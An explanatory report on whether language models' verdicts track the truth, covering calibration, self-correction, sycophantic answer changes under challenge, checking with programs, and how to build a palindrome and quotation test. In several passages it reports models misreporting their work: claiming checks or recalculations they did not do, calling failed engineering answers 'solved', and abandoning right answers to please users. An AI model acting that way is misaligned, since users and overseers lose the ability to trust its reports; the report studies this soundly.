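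Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary training on right and wrong answers made calibration worse. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trained a model to state its confidence after it finished reasoning. The model's accuracy did not fall, most of its remaining errors had low stated confidence, and the strictest measure of confident error fell by more than a factor of ten.

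That study also examined the model's activations and found changes mainly in the last layers. It concludes that the model already had information about its chance of being right, and that training made it better at using this information when stating its confidence. If so, the problem resembles the one with letter counts, which probes could read but the model did not report.

The training labels errors without correcting them. If a model gives a false quotation with 15% confidence, that label may disappear when someone copies the quotation into a court filing. The training does suit formal checks well, because a program can generate any number of strings and grade the model's verdict on each one.

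### What readers believe

A well-calibrated model can still mislead people if its wording doesn't convey its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* measured this by having people read a model's explanation of its answer and judge how likely the answer was to be right. The table compares their judgements of GPT-3.5's answers with the model's own confidence:

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
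|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| Readers, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| Readers, reworded explanations (two experiments) | 0.150 and 0.158 | 0.694 and 0.678 |

Readers given the model's usual explanations were overconfident in the model and only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The results for PaLM 2 were similar, with an AUROC of 0.602 for readers and 0.746 for the model. Both models' explanations left out information the models had about their likely errors.

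The reworded explanations expressed more doubt when the model's confidence was lower. This closed more than half of the gap in AUROC between readers and the model. It is the best evidence here that hedging can help people, provided the hedges follow an informative signal. The models are old, but the method would work with any model that has a usable confidence score.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar thinks a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question. Since developers choose a chatbot's manner separately from its knowledge, a friendlier version could gain trust without becoming more accurate.

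Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025) found in an online experiment, reported in *Can you imagine?*, that hallucinations lowered users' satisfaction with a service chatbot less when users perceived it as more human. They recommend that companies make their chatbots human-like. This may improve satisfaction, but satisfied customers may have less reason to check the next answer. Liao and Sundar's study also gave users a website for checking the chatbot's answers, and found that such tools can make people more sceptical.

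## Asking the model to check its answer, and checking with tools

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask the chatbot to check it. The answer and the check both come from the same training, so checking helps only if it adds something, such as written-out steps, a narrower question or information from outside the model.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In 2023, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not a prime number, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and when asked separately, GPT-4 recognised that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) use this example in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* to show how a model can commit to a wrong answer and then make further false claims to defend it.

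"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before giving any reasoning. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 17%. The researchers then asked each model, in a new conversation, about the false claims from its explanations. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

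The narrower question therefore seems to have helped. But these percentages cover only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%.

Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. When the final answer was still wrong, about 95% of the replies contained a claim that the model could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

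Newer models also build on their own errors. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), 128 of 600 answers from three models contained a factual error followed by at least one claim that depended on it. In Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a claim from the smallest Qwen3 model tested was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71.

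Chakrabarti's figures suggest that bigger models are more reliable, although Chakrabarti concludes the opposite. After a true claim, the chance that the next was false fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after a false claim. The link between errors may also come partly from the topic, since a model that knows little about a person will get several facts wrong. But the link remained when Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed true and false claims, so the topic is less likely to explain all of it.

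Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. A check that relies on the model's uncertainty is therefore more likely to miss the later errors.

### Recognising false sentences

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested whether a model can spot false sentences that it wrote itself. Each model paraphrased true sentences and then changed one fact in each, for example by turning a musician from Scotland into one from Ireland. The researchers then asked the same model whether each sentence contained misinformation. GPT-4 Turbo's results were:

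| | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences caught | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| True sentences wrongly flagged | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Accuracy | 59.9% | 74.0% |

The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision, the share of flagged sentences that were false. Precision fell only from 86.8% to 84.9% even though false alarms tripled. Reasoning still helped overall, probably because the model wrote down relevant facts before judging each sentence.

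When using reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects with more Wikipedia page views. Self-checking is therefore least reliable on subjects the model has learned least about, where it is also most likely to have fabricated something.

The models are old, and the false sentences were deliberate. When the researchers blanked out the changed fact and had the model fill it in, it gave the same false answer only 3.17% of the time, so the model would not have made most of these errors by itself. Errors that a model does make by itself may be harder to catch, because it already assigns them a high probability.

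*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares errors in a model's own output with the same errors in text from someone else. On average, models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 41.4%. The models could often find these errors but didn't start looking for them. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

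### Revising without outside help

When a model reviews its answers, it needs to correct the wrong ones without changing the right ones. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again, but didn't tell them which were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

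Some earlier reports of successful self-correction measured improvement over a poor first attempt. On one writing task, having the model review its answers raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without any review, and reviewing those answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

Measuring this trade-off takes two rates:

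Recovery rate = wrong answers that the model corrects ÷ all its wrong answers

Harm rate = right answers that the model spoils ÷ all its right answers

If a is the accuracy before revision, then

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied these measures to 29 open models. Two of the results show how much the starting accuracy matters:

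| | Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | Llama-3.1-8B, maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) |
| Recovery rate | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) |
| Harm rate | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +25.5 points |

Both models corrected 35% of their errors. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because it had few right answers at the start. A model that starts at 90% accuracy improves only if the share of errors it corrects is more than nine times the share of right answers it makes wrong. The smaller model's first score is very low for school maths, so its gain may partly reflect a poor first attempt, as in Huang and colleagues' writing task.

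Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions and 10 of 28 on the maths problems. The models didn't all use the same settings, so these counts are evidence that results vary, but weaker evidence of how often revision fails in general.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that newer models gained more from self-correction on problems where checking is easier than solving. One such problem is finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula, which can be very hard, although anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting the values. On this task, self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the model changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right but 13.25% from right to wrong,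 so its accuracy fell slightly.

Writing a palindrome is like the logic problem, because checking a finished one is easier than inventing it. When the model judges whether a given string is a palindrome, checking the answer isn't always easier than producing it. A "no" is easy to recheck if the model names a mismatched pair of letters, but rechecking a "yes" means repeating every comparison.

### What "are you sure?" measures

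"Are you sure?" adds no information about the question, but people often ask it when they think an answer is wrong. A model that changes its answer may have found a mistake, or it may be deferring to the user's apparent disagreement. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or pleases a user at the expense of the truth.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models in 67,640 conversations. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. All ten changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so a change was some evidence that the first answer was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

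Challenging an answer with "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Neither challenge gives any evidence about the answer, so the gap suggests that much of the extra loss came from deference to the user.

*Certainty robustness* (2026) asked "Are you sure?" after each of 200 questions. The rates below follow from its counts:

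| Model | Right before | Right after | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 (1%) | 7 (23%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 (7%) | 10 (14%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 (54%) | 6 (9%) |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with almost the same accuracy, but the challenge halved GPT-5.2's score and barely affected Claude's. Gemini's changes were more often improvements than mistakes. Few answers were corrected, and all three models date from late 2025, so later versions may behave differently.

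A model can have a low harm rate because it never changes its answers. *Who Flips?* (2026), for example, measures only how often models abandon right answers, so it can't show whether a model that keeps its right answers would also keep its wrong ones.

Asking a model to double-check can lower its accuracy even if it corrects wrong answers at the same rate as it spoils right ones, because it may have more right answers to spoil. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that small models spoiled right answers at three to five times the rate at which they corrected wrong ones, while the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The paper describes double-checking as roughly neutral for those larger models, but if both rates are 20%, a model that starts at 80% accuracy loses 16 percentage points and gains back only 4.

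One way to isolate deference to the user is to ask for a final answer with and without a sign of the user's opinion. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5. On one item, the model's final answer was "acceptable" after a neutral request, but "wrong" when the request began with the user saying they were "fairly confident this was wrong".

The same study shows why a model's claim to have checked its answer is poor evidence. Haiku had to decide whether a number would be smaller or larger than 93.5 after 54 rounds of a calculation. The true number was 87. Haiku first answered "smaller", which was right, though it gave the number as 93. When challenged, it claimed to recalculate, showed no working and changed its answer to "larger". It also referred to a pattern repeating every 18 rounds, which doesn't exist.

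Letting a model write a longer reply may reduce confident errors. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that whether models give in to pushback or correct themselves depends on how long their replies are allowed to be. Asking again may not be enough, since *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that bare challenges made models abandon right answers, and that neither challenges nor repeated questions led them to correct wrong ones.

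### Repetition and sustained pressure

Users can also repeat a false statement instead of questioning an answer. In an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona gave seven models 100 false statements, including that a square has five sides, and repeated each one up to 50 times. According to the Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first, but after 50 repetitions it had accepted 18 of them. It went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement in 34 of its 100 conversations.

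Under repetition, the share of responses that affirmed a false statement ranged from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. Models were more likely to affirm false statements about obscure subjects. When the researchers showed the models their false affirmations in new conversations, four of the seven corrected all of them. However, every statement was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would have scored perfectly. According to Kelley's article *Study*, on the university's website, DeepSeek ranked as the easiest to persuade mainly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic replies.

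Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, examined what happens after a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. They tested eight small open models, using only questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then argued for a particular false answer for up to four turns, first contradicting the model and finally appealing to authority.

Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer on 300 of 313 questions, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so on 62 of 67, a similar rate. When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, DeepSeek dropped the false answer and gave the right one in all 62 cases, while Llama did so in only 24 of its 300.

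Llama answered 267 of the 300 questions correctly in a new conversation, so it hadn't lost the facts. But that comparison changed the wording of the question as well as the conversation history. In a stricter test on 46 cases, Dutta and colleagues kept the final question the same. Llama got 16 right with the full conversation and 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. They found no statistically reliable effect of this kind in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

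Starting a new conversation therefore helps in some cases but does harm in others. Dutta and colleagues tested a program that, whenever a model reversed its answer, asked it the question twice in new conversations and used the result only if both answers agreed. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. In a separate test where the user's correction was valid, it reduced correct answers from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations left out the user's evidence too.

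### Checking a palindrome with a program

A program can settle a formal check without relying on the model's judgement. This one, in the programming language Python, follows the palindrome rule from the start of this report:

```python
def check(text):
    s = [c for c in text.lower() if c.isalnum()]
    i, j = 0, len(s) - 1
    while i < j:
        if s[i] != s[j]:
            return f"No: letter {i+1} is {s[i]}, letter {j+1} is {s[j]}"
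        i, j = i + 1, j - 1
    return "Yes"
```

The line that begins with `s` changes capitals to lower case and keeps only letters and digits. The program then compares characters from the two ends, moving inward until it finds a mismatch or reaches the middle. Python counts positions from 0, so the 21 letters of "A man, a plan, a camel: Panama" have positions 0 to 20:

| i | j | Characters | Result |
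|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | a, a | Continue |
| 1 | 19 | m, m | Continue |
| 2 | 18 | a, a | Continue |
| 3 | 17 | n, n | Continue |
| 4 | 16 | a, a | Continue |
| 5 | 15 | p, p | Continue |
| 6 | 14 | l, l | Continue |
| 7 | 13 | a, e | Stop |

The program returns "No: letter 8 is a, letter 14 is e", which a reader can confirm by counting. The program works as well on an unpublished string as on a famous one.

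Many chatbots can write and run such a program, but their answers can still be wrong. The model may not run the program at all, especially if the phrase looks familiar. It may also say it checked when it didn't, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The application's record of which programs ran is better evidence than the model's own account.

The model may also miscopy the string. If it passes "canal" to the program instead of "camel", the program correctly returns "Yes" for the wrong sentence. Current models still make such errors, so it is safer for the application to pass the user's text directly to the program.

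Another possible error is using the wrong normalisation rule. A common shortcut compares the raw text with its reverse, which rejects even the original Panama sentence. Accents cause subtler errors. The Spanish palindrome "Dábale arroz a la zorra el abad" works only if á counts as a. Computers can store á either as one character or as a plain a followed by a separate accent mark, and the two look identical on screen. The program above rejects the sentence in the first form but accepts it in the second, because it discards the separate mark.

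Finally, the model can misreport a correct result. Opus 5 did something similar when it reported overloaded beams as "solved". Showing the program's output next to the model's answer lets the user catch the error.

### Searching for an exact quotation

A quotation check needs the source text as well as the quotation:

```python
def tidy(text):
    text = text.replace("’", "'").replace("“", '"').replace("”", '"')
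    return " ".join(text.lower().split())

def find_quote(quote, source):
    return tidy(quote) in tidy(source)
```

The `tidy` function makes curly and straight quotation marks match, ignores capitals, and reduces line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces. The other function searches for the quotation as one continuous piece of text.

The search returns False for Perplexity's altered quotation from Sharon Graham. Five of its ten words match hers in order, including "of up to £8,000", so a program that allowed partial matches might have accepted the quotation.

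Loosening the rule can cause errors in other ways too. A program that removed all punctuation would wrongly approve ChatGPT's Trudeau quotation, "stupid trade war", because those three words appear together in articles that quoted only "stupid". The stricter program above would reject it, because those articles have a quotation mark after "stupid".

But strict matching can also fail a legitimate quotation because of a hyphen at the end of a line, an omission marked with dots or a word added in square brackets. A False result therefore doesn't prove that the quotation was invented, and someone should check the source.

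As with palindromes, the model may skip the search or misreport its result. It may also supply the source text from memory instead of opening the document, and then the program compares two pieces of the model's own writing. Even a correct match shows only that the words appear in that text, not who said them. The program would also approve "balanced and fair" as a quotation from someone who had said "not balanced and fair".

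### How much outside checks help

Huang and colleagues measured how much a perfect outside check could improve accuracy. They used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, whereas it fell to 75.1% after one round of revision without the key. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%.

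These gains are an upper limit for that method, because a user with an answer key wouldn't need the model. For palindromes and letter counts, however, a short program can supply the right verdict. On a yes-or-no question, that verdict also leaves the model nothing to revise, because if "yes" is wrong, the answer is "no".

Search tools have helped less consistently. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate in HalluHard, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Search helps only if the results are relevant and the model represents them correctly.

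Zhang and colleagues provoked false explanations with three kinds of question, all of which have reliable outside checks. A program can test whether a number is prime or follow a list of flights. A biographical database can show where a senator studied, though it may contain errors.

Other claims have no exact checker. A program can find a quotation, but it can't apply a fixed rule to decide whether a paraphrase is fair, whether a source supports a conclusion or why a war began. People who check such claims by hand sometimes disagree, as HalluHard's two postgraduate students did. A second model can assess these claims, but it may be wrong for the same reasons as the first. If a private event left no record, there may be nothing to search.

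## How to build a test that shows whether verdicts track the truth

A palindrome test is cheap to build, because a program can generate the strings and compute the right verdicts. But a careless design can give a good score to a model that never compares two letters. The design described here uses 200 palindromes, each paired with a near miss, and each choice prevents a particular false conclusion:

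| Design choice | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Pair each palindrome with a near miss | A model that says yes to everything can recognise palindromes |
| Ask about half of the pairs in reverse | A habit of saying "yes" is a judgement about the string |
| Add new strings to the famous ones | A memorised answer is a check |
| Vary the length | Success on short words carries over to long sentences |
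| Match token counts | An effect of tokenization is an effect of the letters |
| Allow abstention, with a stated penalty | A forced guess is a firm verdict |
| Ask for a confidence value | Every wrong verdict is a confident error |
| Repeat each question | A lucky answer is an ability |
| Run with tools on and off | A program's success is the model's own |
| Grade by program | A grader's mistake is the model's mistake |

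### Building the pairs

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended near misses for language tests in general. They made small edits to questions from ten existing tests, usually to change the right answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions. The researchers made the edits by hand because, for most language tasks, a program that could reliably change the right answer would already need to be able to do the task, though for palindromes such a program takes only a few lines of code.

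It can make a near miss in two ways:

| | String | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Palindrome | kelopolek | None |
| One letter changed | kelopomek | 1 |
| Two letters swapped | keolpolek | 2 |

The test needs some non-palindromes made by changing one letter of a palindrome and others made by swapping two letters. In a palindrome, at most one letter can occur an odd number of times. Changing one letter usually breaks this rule, so a model could reject "kelopomek" by counting letters without comparing their positions. Swapping two letters leaves the counts unchanged, so this shortcut doesn't work. Acharya and colleagues had to remove similar shortcuts before their probes could measure letter counts.

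The edits should fall at different distances from the ends, so that a model comparing only the outer letters fails on many of them. Changing the middle letter of an odd-length palindrome leaves it a palindrome, so the program should check every finished string.

About 40 of the palindromes can be famous, such as the Panama sentence, and the program can generate the other 160, each 5 to 60 letters long. If a model does well on the generated pairs but accepts the camel version of the Panama sentence, familiarity is probably overriding a check the model can otherwise do.

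A near miss of a familiar phrase may split into more tokens than the original, so the program can generate several for each palindrome and keep one with the same number of tokens. Larni and colleagues matched their random strings to English words by length but not by token count. Exact matching isn't always possible, because models use different tokenizers and some companies don't publish theirs. A second run with a space between letters helps, since each letter then usually becomes its own token.

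It's also best to choose the strings without consulting any model. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested grammar with sentences that at least two of five chosen models had misjudged. That made the test hard, but it also put models related to those five at a disadvantage. On sentences selected without Meta's model, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the field, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

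### Asking in reverse

In M-GATE, models were asked whether a sentence contained any grammar or spelling issues, and most of their errors were "no" answers. They may have judged faulty sentences to be correct, or they may have favoured the word "no". Reversing some of the questions, to ask whether the sentence is free of issues, would help separate these explanations.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions in both forms, such as whether it is true that someone who "must" be at a party will probably be there, and whether it is false. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right or on questions where "no" is right, whichever was lower. Only nine models scored above 50%. The smallest Qwen3 model had an overall accuracy of 54.8% but scored 9.5% on this measure, because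 it nearly always said yes. Others, such as Granite 3.2, leaned strongly towards no. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could, so these results describe quick answers.

"Is this not a palindrome?" is a poor choice for the reversed question. English speakers often use "Is it not...?" to invite agreement, so a "yes" could mean that the text is a palindrome or that it isn't. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it not correct that...?" and "Is it not valid...?" with versions using "incorrect" and "invalid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" but 33.6% with "not", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous question.

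Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided negation in their questions by swapping the two things compared. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. Some of those answers included the argument that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

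A palindrome question has nothing to swap, but its opposite can still be worded without "not". Half of the pairs can get the question "Does this string read the same backwards?" and the other half "Does this string read differently backwards?", each with the normalisation rule. The halves should be chosen at random.

Both strings in a pair must get the same question. If the model were asked whether the palindrome reads the same backwards and whether the near miss reads differently backwards, the right answer would be yes both times, and a model that always answered yes would get the pair right.

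### Wording, abstention and repeats

Small changes to a prompt can alter many verdicts. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tested whether models that read images accept false citations of the Qur'an, using two wordings of the same request, one of them designed to reduce bias. On 1,800 false citations, that wording corrected 603 errors by InternVL3.5-38B and added none. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it corrected 51 errors and added 51 others, so the total number of errors stayed the same although 102 verdicts changed. A palindrome test should therefore use several wordings, chosen in advance, and report the result for each one instead of only the best.

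The answer format also affects verdicts. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that models favour whatever answer the instructions give as an example, so the prompt shouldn't contain a sample verdict. The order of the options can matter too. One model in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) chose option A about 80% of the time, whether A meant "true" or "false".

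*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that models tend to pick "true" or "false" before solving the problem, and added an instruction to solve it first. A tester can run a palindrome test twice, asking the model for an immediate verdict the first time and for its working before the verdict the second time. The difference between the two scores shows how much the working helps.

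If a test allows only "yes" or "no", the model can't hedge. The prompt should offer "can't tell" as a third answer and state the scoring rule, for example 1 point for a right verdict, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong verdict. Under that rule, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% confident. The results should also list abstentions separately. Hasan and colleagues counted unclear replies as wrong, which gave a small DeepSeek model an accuracy of 20.2%, but 61.5% of its replies were unclear, and it was right on about 52% of the rest.

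After each verdict, the model gives a confidence from 0 to 100%. The researchers should decide beforehand what counts as a confident error, say a wrong verdict at 90% or above.

Each question should be asked five times, each time in a new conversation. Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 twice about 18 impossible engineering problems. It rejected a similar number each time, nine and then eight, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18. The palindrome test has 400 strings, each asked about five times with tools on and five times with tools off, so it needs 4,000 answers per model for each wording.

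### Scoring the pairs

A model gets credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) uses the same rule for groups of slightly different questions. The table compares it with ordinary accuracy for five ways of answering, none of which is a sound check:

| How the model answers | Verdicts right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% |
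| Always "no" | 50% | 0% |
| Treats every string as a palindrome | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Compares the letters, but reads "differently" as "the same" | 50% | 50% |

Coin-tossing scores 25% because both tosses have to come out right, and ½ × ½ = ¼. The last model gets every direct question right and every reversed one wrong, so the test should also report separate scores for the two kinds of question.

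Suppose a model gets 180 of the 200 pairs right, or 90%. Another 200 pairs would give a slightly different score by chance. The standard error measures this variation:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, either way, so the score of 90% has an interval of roughly 86% to 94%.

This formula is unreliable for very high or low scores. For 200 right out of 200, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for small tests and discusses alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from about 98% to 100%. Even that range applies only to strings like the ones tested. As Gardner and colleagues point out, tests with near misses can show that a model lacks an ability but can't prove that it has one.

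In the formula, n must be the number of pairs, not the number of answers. Repeating the test five times on 200 pairs gives 1,000 results, and using n = 1,000 would shrink the interval to about 2 points. But the repeats use the same strings, so they provide less information than 1,000 different pairs would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions can make the standard error more than three times as large. A simple solution is to average the five results for each pair and treat the 200 averages as the data.

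### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, the pairs on which they differ show which one is better. In this example, model A gets 90% of the pairs right and model B gets 84%, with one run each:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

McNemar's test ignores the 172 pairs on which both models were right or both were wrong. If the models were equally good, each of the other 28 pairs would be as likely to favour A as B. With b for the pairs that only A got right and c for those that only B got right, the test computes

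χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|20 − 8| − 1)² / 28 ≈ 4.3

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good, so the result favours A. With fewer than 25 disagreements, *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing test results, calculates the probability exactly, treating each disagreement as a coin toss. Here the exact method gives about 3.6%.

Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of strings would give a p-value of about 7%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains that pairing makes the test more sensitive because it controls for how hard each item is. The result also depends on how often A and B disagree. If A alone had been right on 30 pairs and B alone on 18, the scores would still be 90% and 84%, but χ² would be only 2.5.

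Comparing many models can also make chance differences look real. Ten models make 45 possible comparisons, and even if all ten were equally good, about two of those would pass the 5% significance threshold. Yang and Wang corrected for the number of comparisons and wrote down their main ones before collecting the data. They labelled the rest as exploratory.

### Grading errors and leaked items

The program that generates the strings also produces the right verdicts, so grading only requires finding the verdict in each reply. A program can do this reliably if the model ends with a fixed line such as "Verdict: yes". M-GATE used a program to read more than 98% of replies and a language model to read the rest. M-GATE reports that a check of about 50 of the language model's readings per language found no mistakes.

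Longer replies are harder to grade. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to label each one, then had a stronger model relabel the replies of three models. The two graders agreed on 99.3%, but they could still share mistakes, and pair scoring magnifies any grading error. If a grader misreads 3% of verdicts at random, even a perfect model would be scored right on only about 94% of pairs (0.97²).

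Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data. Burkert and colleagues keep their scored sentences private and publish only examples. For palindromes, researchers can publish the whole program and generate new strings for every test. They can't replace the famous palindromes this way, so they should keep those results separate.

### Controls in published tests

Several published tests include some of these controls:

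| Test | Controls | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Larni and colleagues (palindromes and other exact tasks) | Equal numbers of yes and no items, random strings matched in length, grading by program | One wording, no abstention |
| Hasan and colleagues (logical inference) | Reversed questions, several wordings | One answer per prompt, no credit for abstention |
| Arcuschin and colleagues (factual comparisons) | Reversed pairs, ten answers per question | Abstention only in an extra experiment |
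| Burkert and colleagues (grammar) | Equal numbers of yes and no items, private items, repeated runs | One wording, no abstention |
| Yang and Wang (engineering) | Valid and flawed versions of problems, a confidence threshold, Python on and off | Repeats for only two models |

Yang and Wang's test is the closest to the design described here, though it covers engineering problems. In an extra experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues let models answer "N/A". This slightly reduced contradictory answers for most models but didn't eliminate them, so a test that allows abstention still needs reversed questions.

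### A version for quotations

The same design works for quotations, except that each genuine one needs three false versions:

| Version | Example | What the model must know |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Sharon Graham: "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" | That she said these words |
| One word changed | The same quotation with "warning" instead of "mitigation" | The exact wording |
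| Wrong speaker | The genuine words, credited to a council leader | Who said them |
| Wholly invented | A new sentence in her style on the same subject | That she never said it |

Always answering "no" would get 75% of these verdicts right. If the genuine quotation is instead paired with each false version, and a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, always answering "no" scores zero on all three kinds of pair. The three scores should be kept separate, because a model may get the speaker right but the exact wording wrong.

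The changed word must also sound natural, or a model could spot the false version by its style. One check is to show both versions to people who don't know the quotation. If they pick the genuine one much more than half the time, they can identify it from the wording alone.

Running the test with and without the source in the prompt distinguishes errors in comparing a quotation with its source from errors in recalling the source. Without the source, "I don't know" may be the best answer for an obscure quotation.

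Quotations take more work to label than palindromes. Changing a letter in the right place always breaks a palindrome, but a changed quotation may be something the speaker said on another occasion, so researchers have to search the speaker's other speeches and writings. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) makes the same point about factual questions, where researchers have to establish the truth of every edited item. Naming the source in the question, such as a particular edition or transcript, helps because wordings can differ between versions and translations.

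Two people should then check each label independently. In M-GATE, two linguists reviewed every sentence and either could reject it, which removed about 17% of the candidates. Any errors that remain in the labels limit how high a model can score, as grading errors do.

Disputed sayings are harder to label. Many people credit "Let them eat cake" to Marie Antoinette, but there is no good evidence that she said it. Marking "yes" as correct would reward a popular mistake, and no one can prove from the records that "no" is correct. A test can leave such sayings out, as Burkert and colleagues did with contested grammar. This keeps the labels reliable but also removes cases in which a chatbot is likely to repeat a common error.

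Keeping disputed sayings in a separate set that doesn't count toward the pair score avoids both problems. The question can be what the evidence supports, with the options "documented", "credited to someone else in the earliest known source" and "no reliable source found". Each label should include the date of the search, because someone may later find an earlier source.
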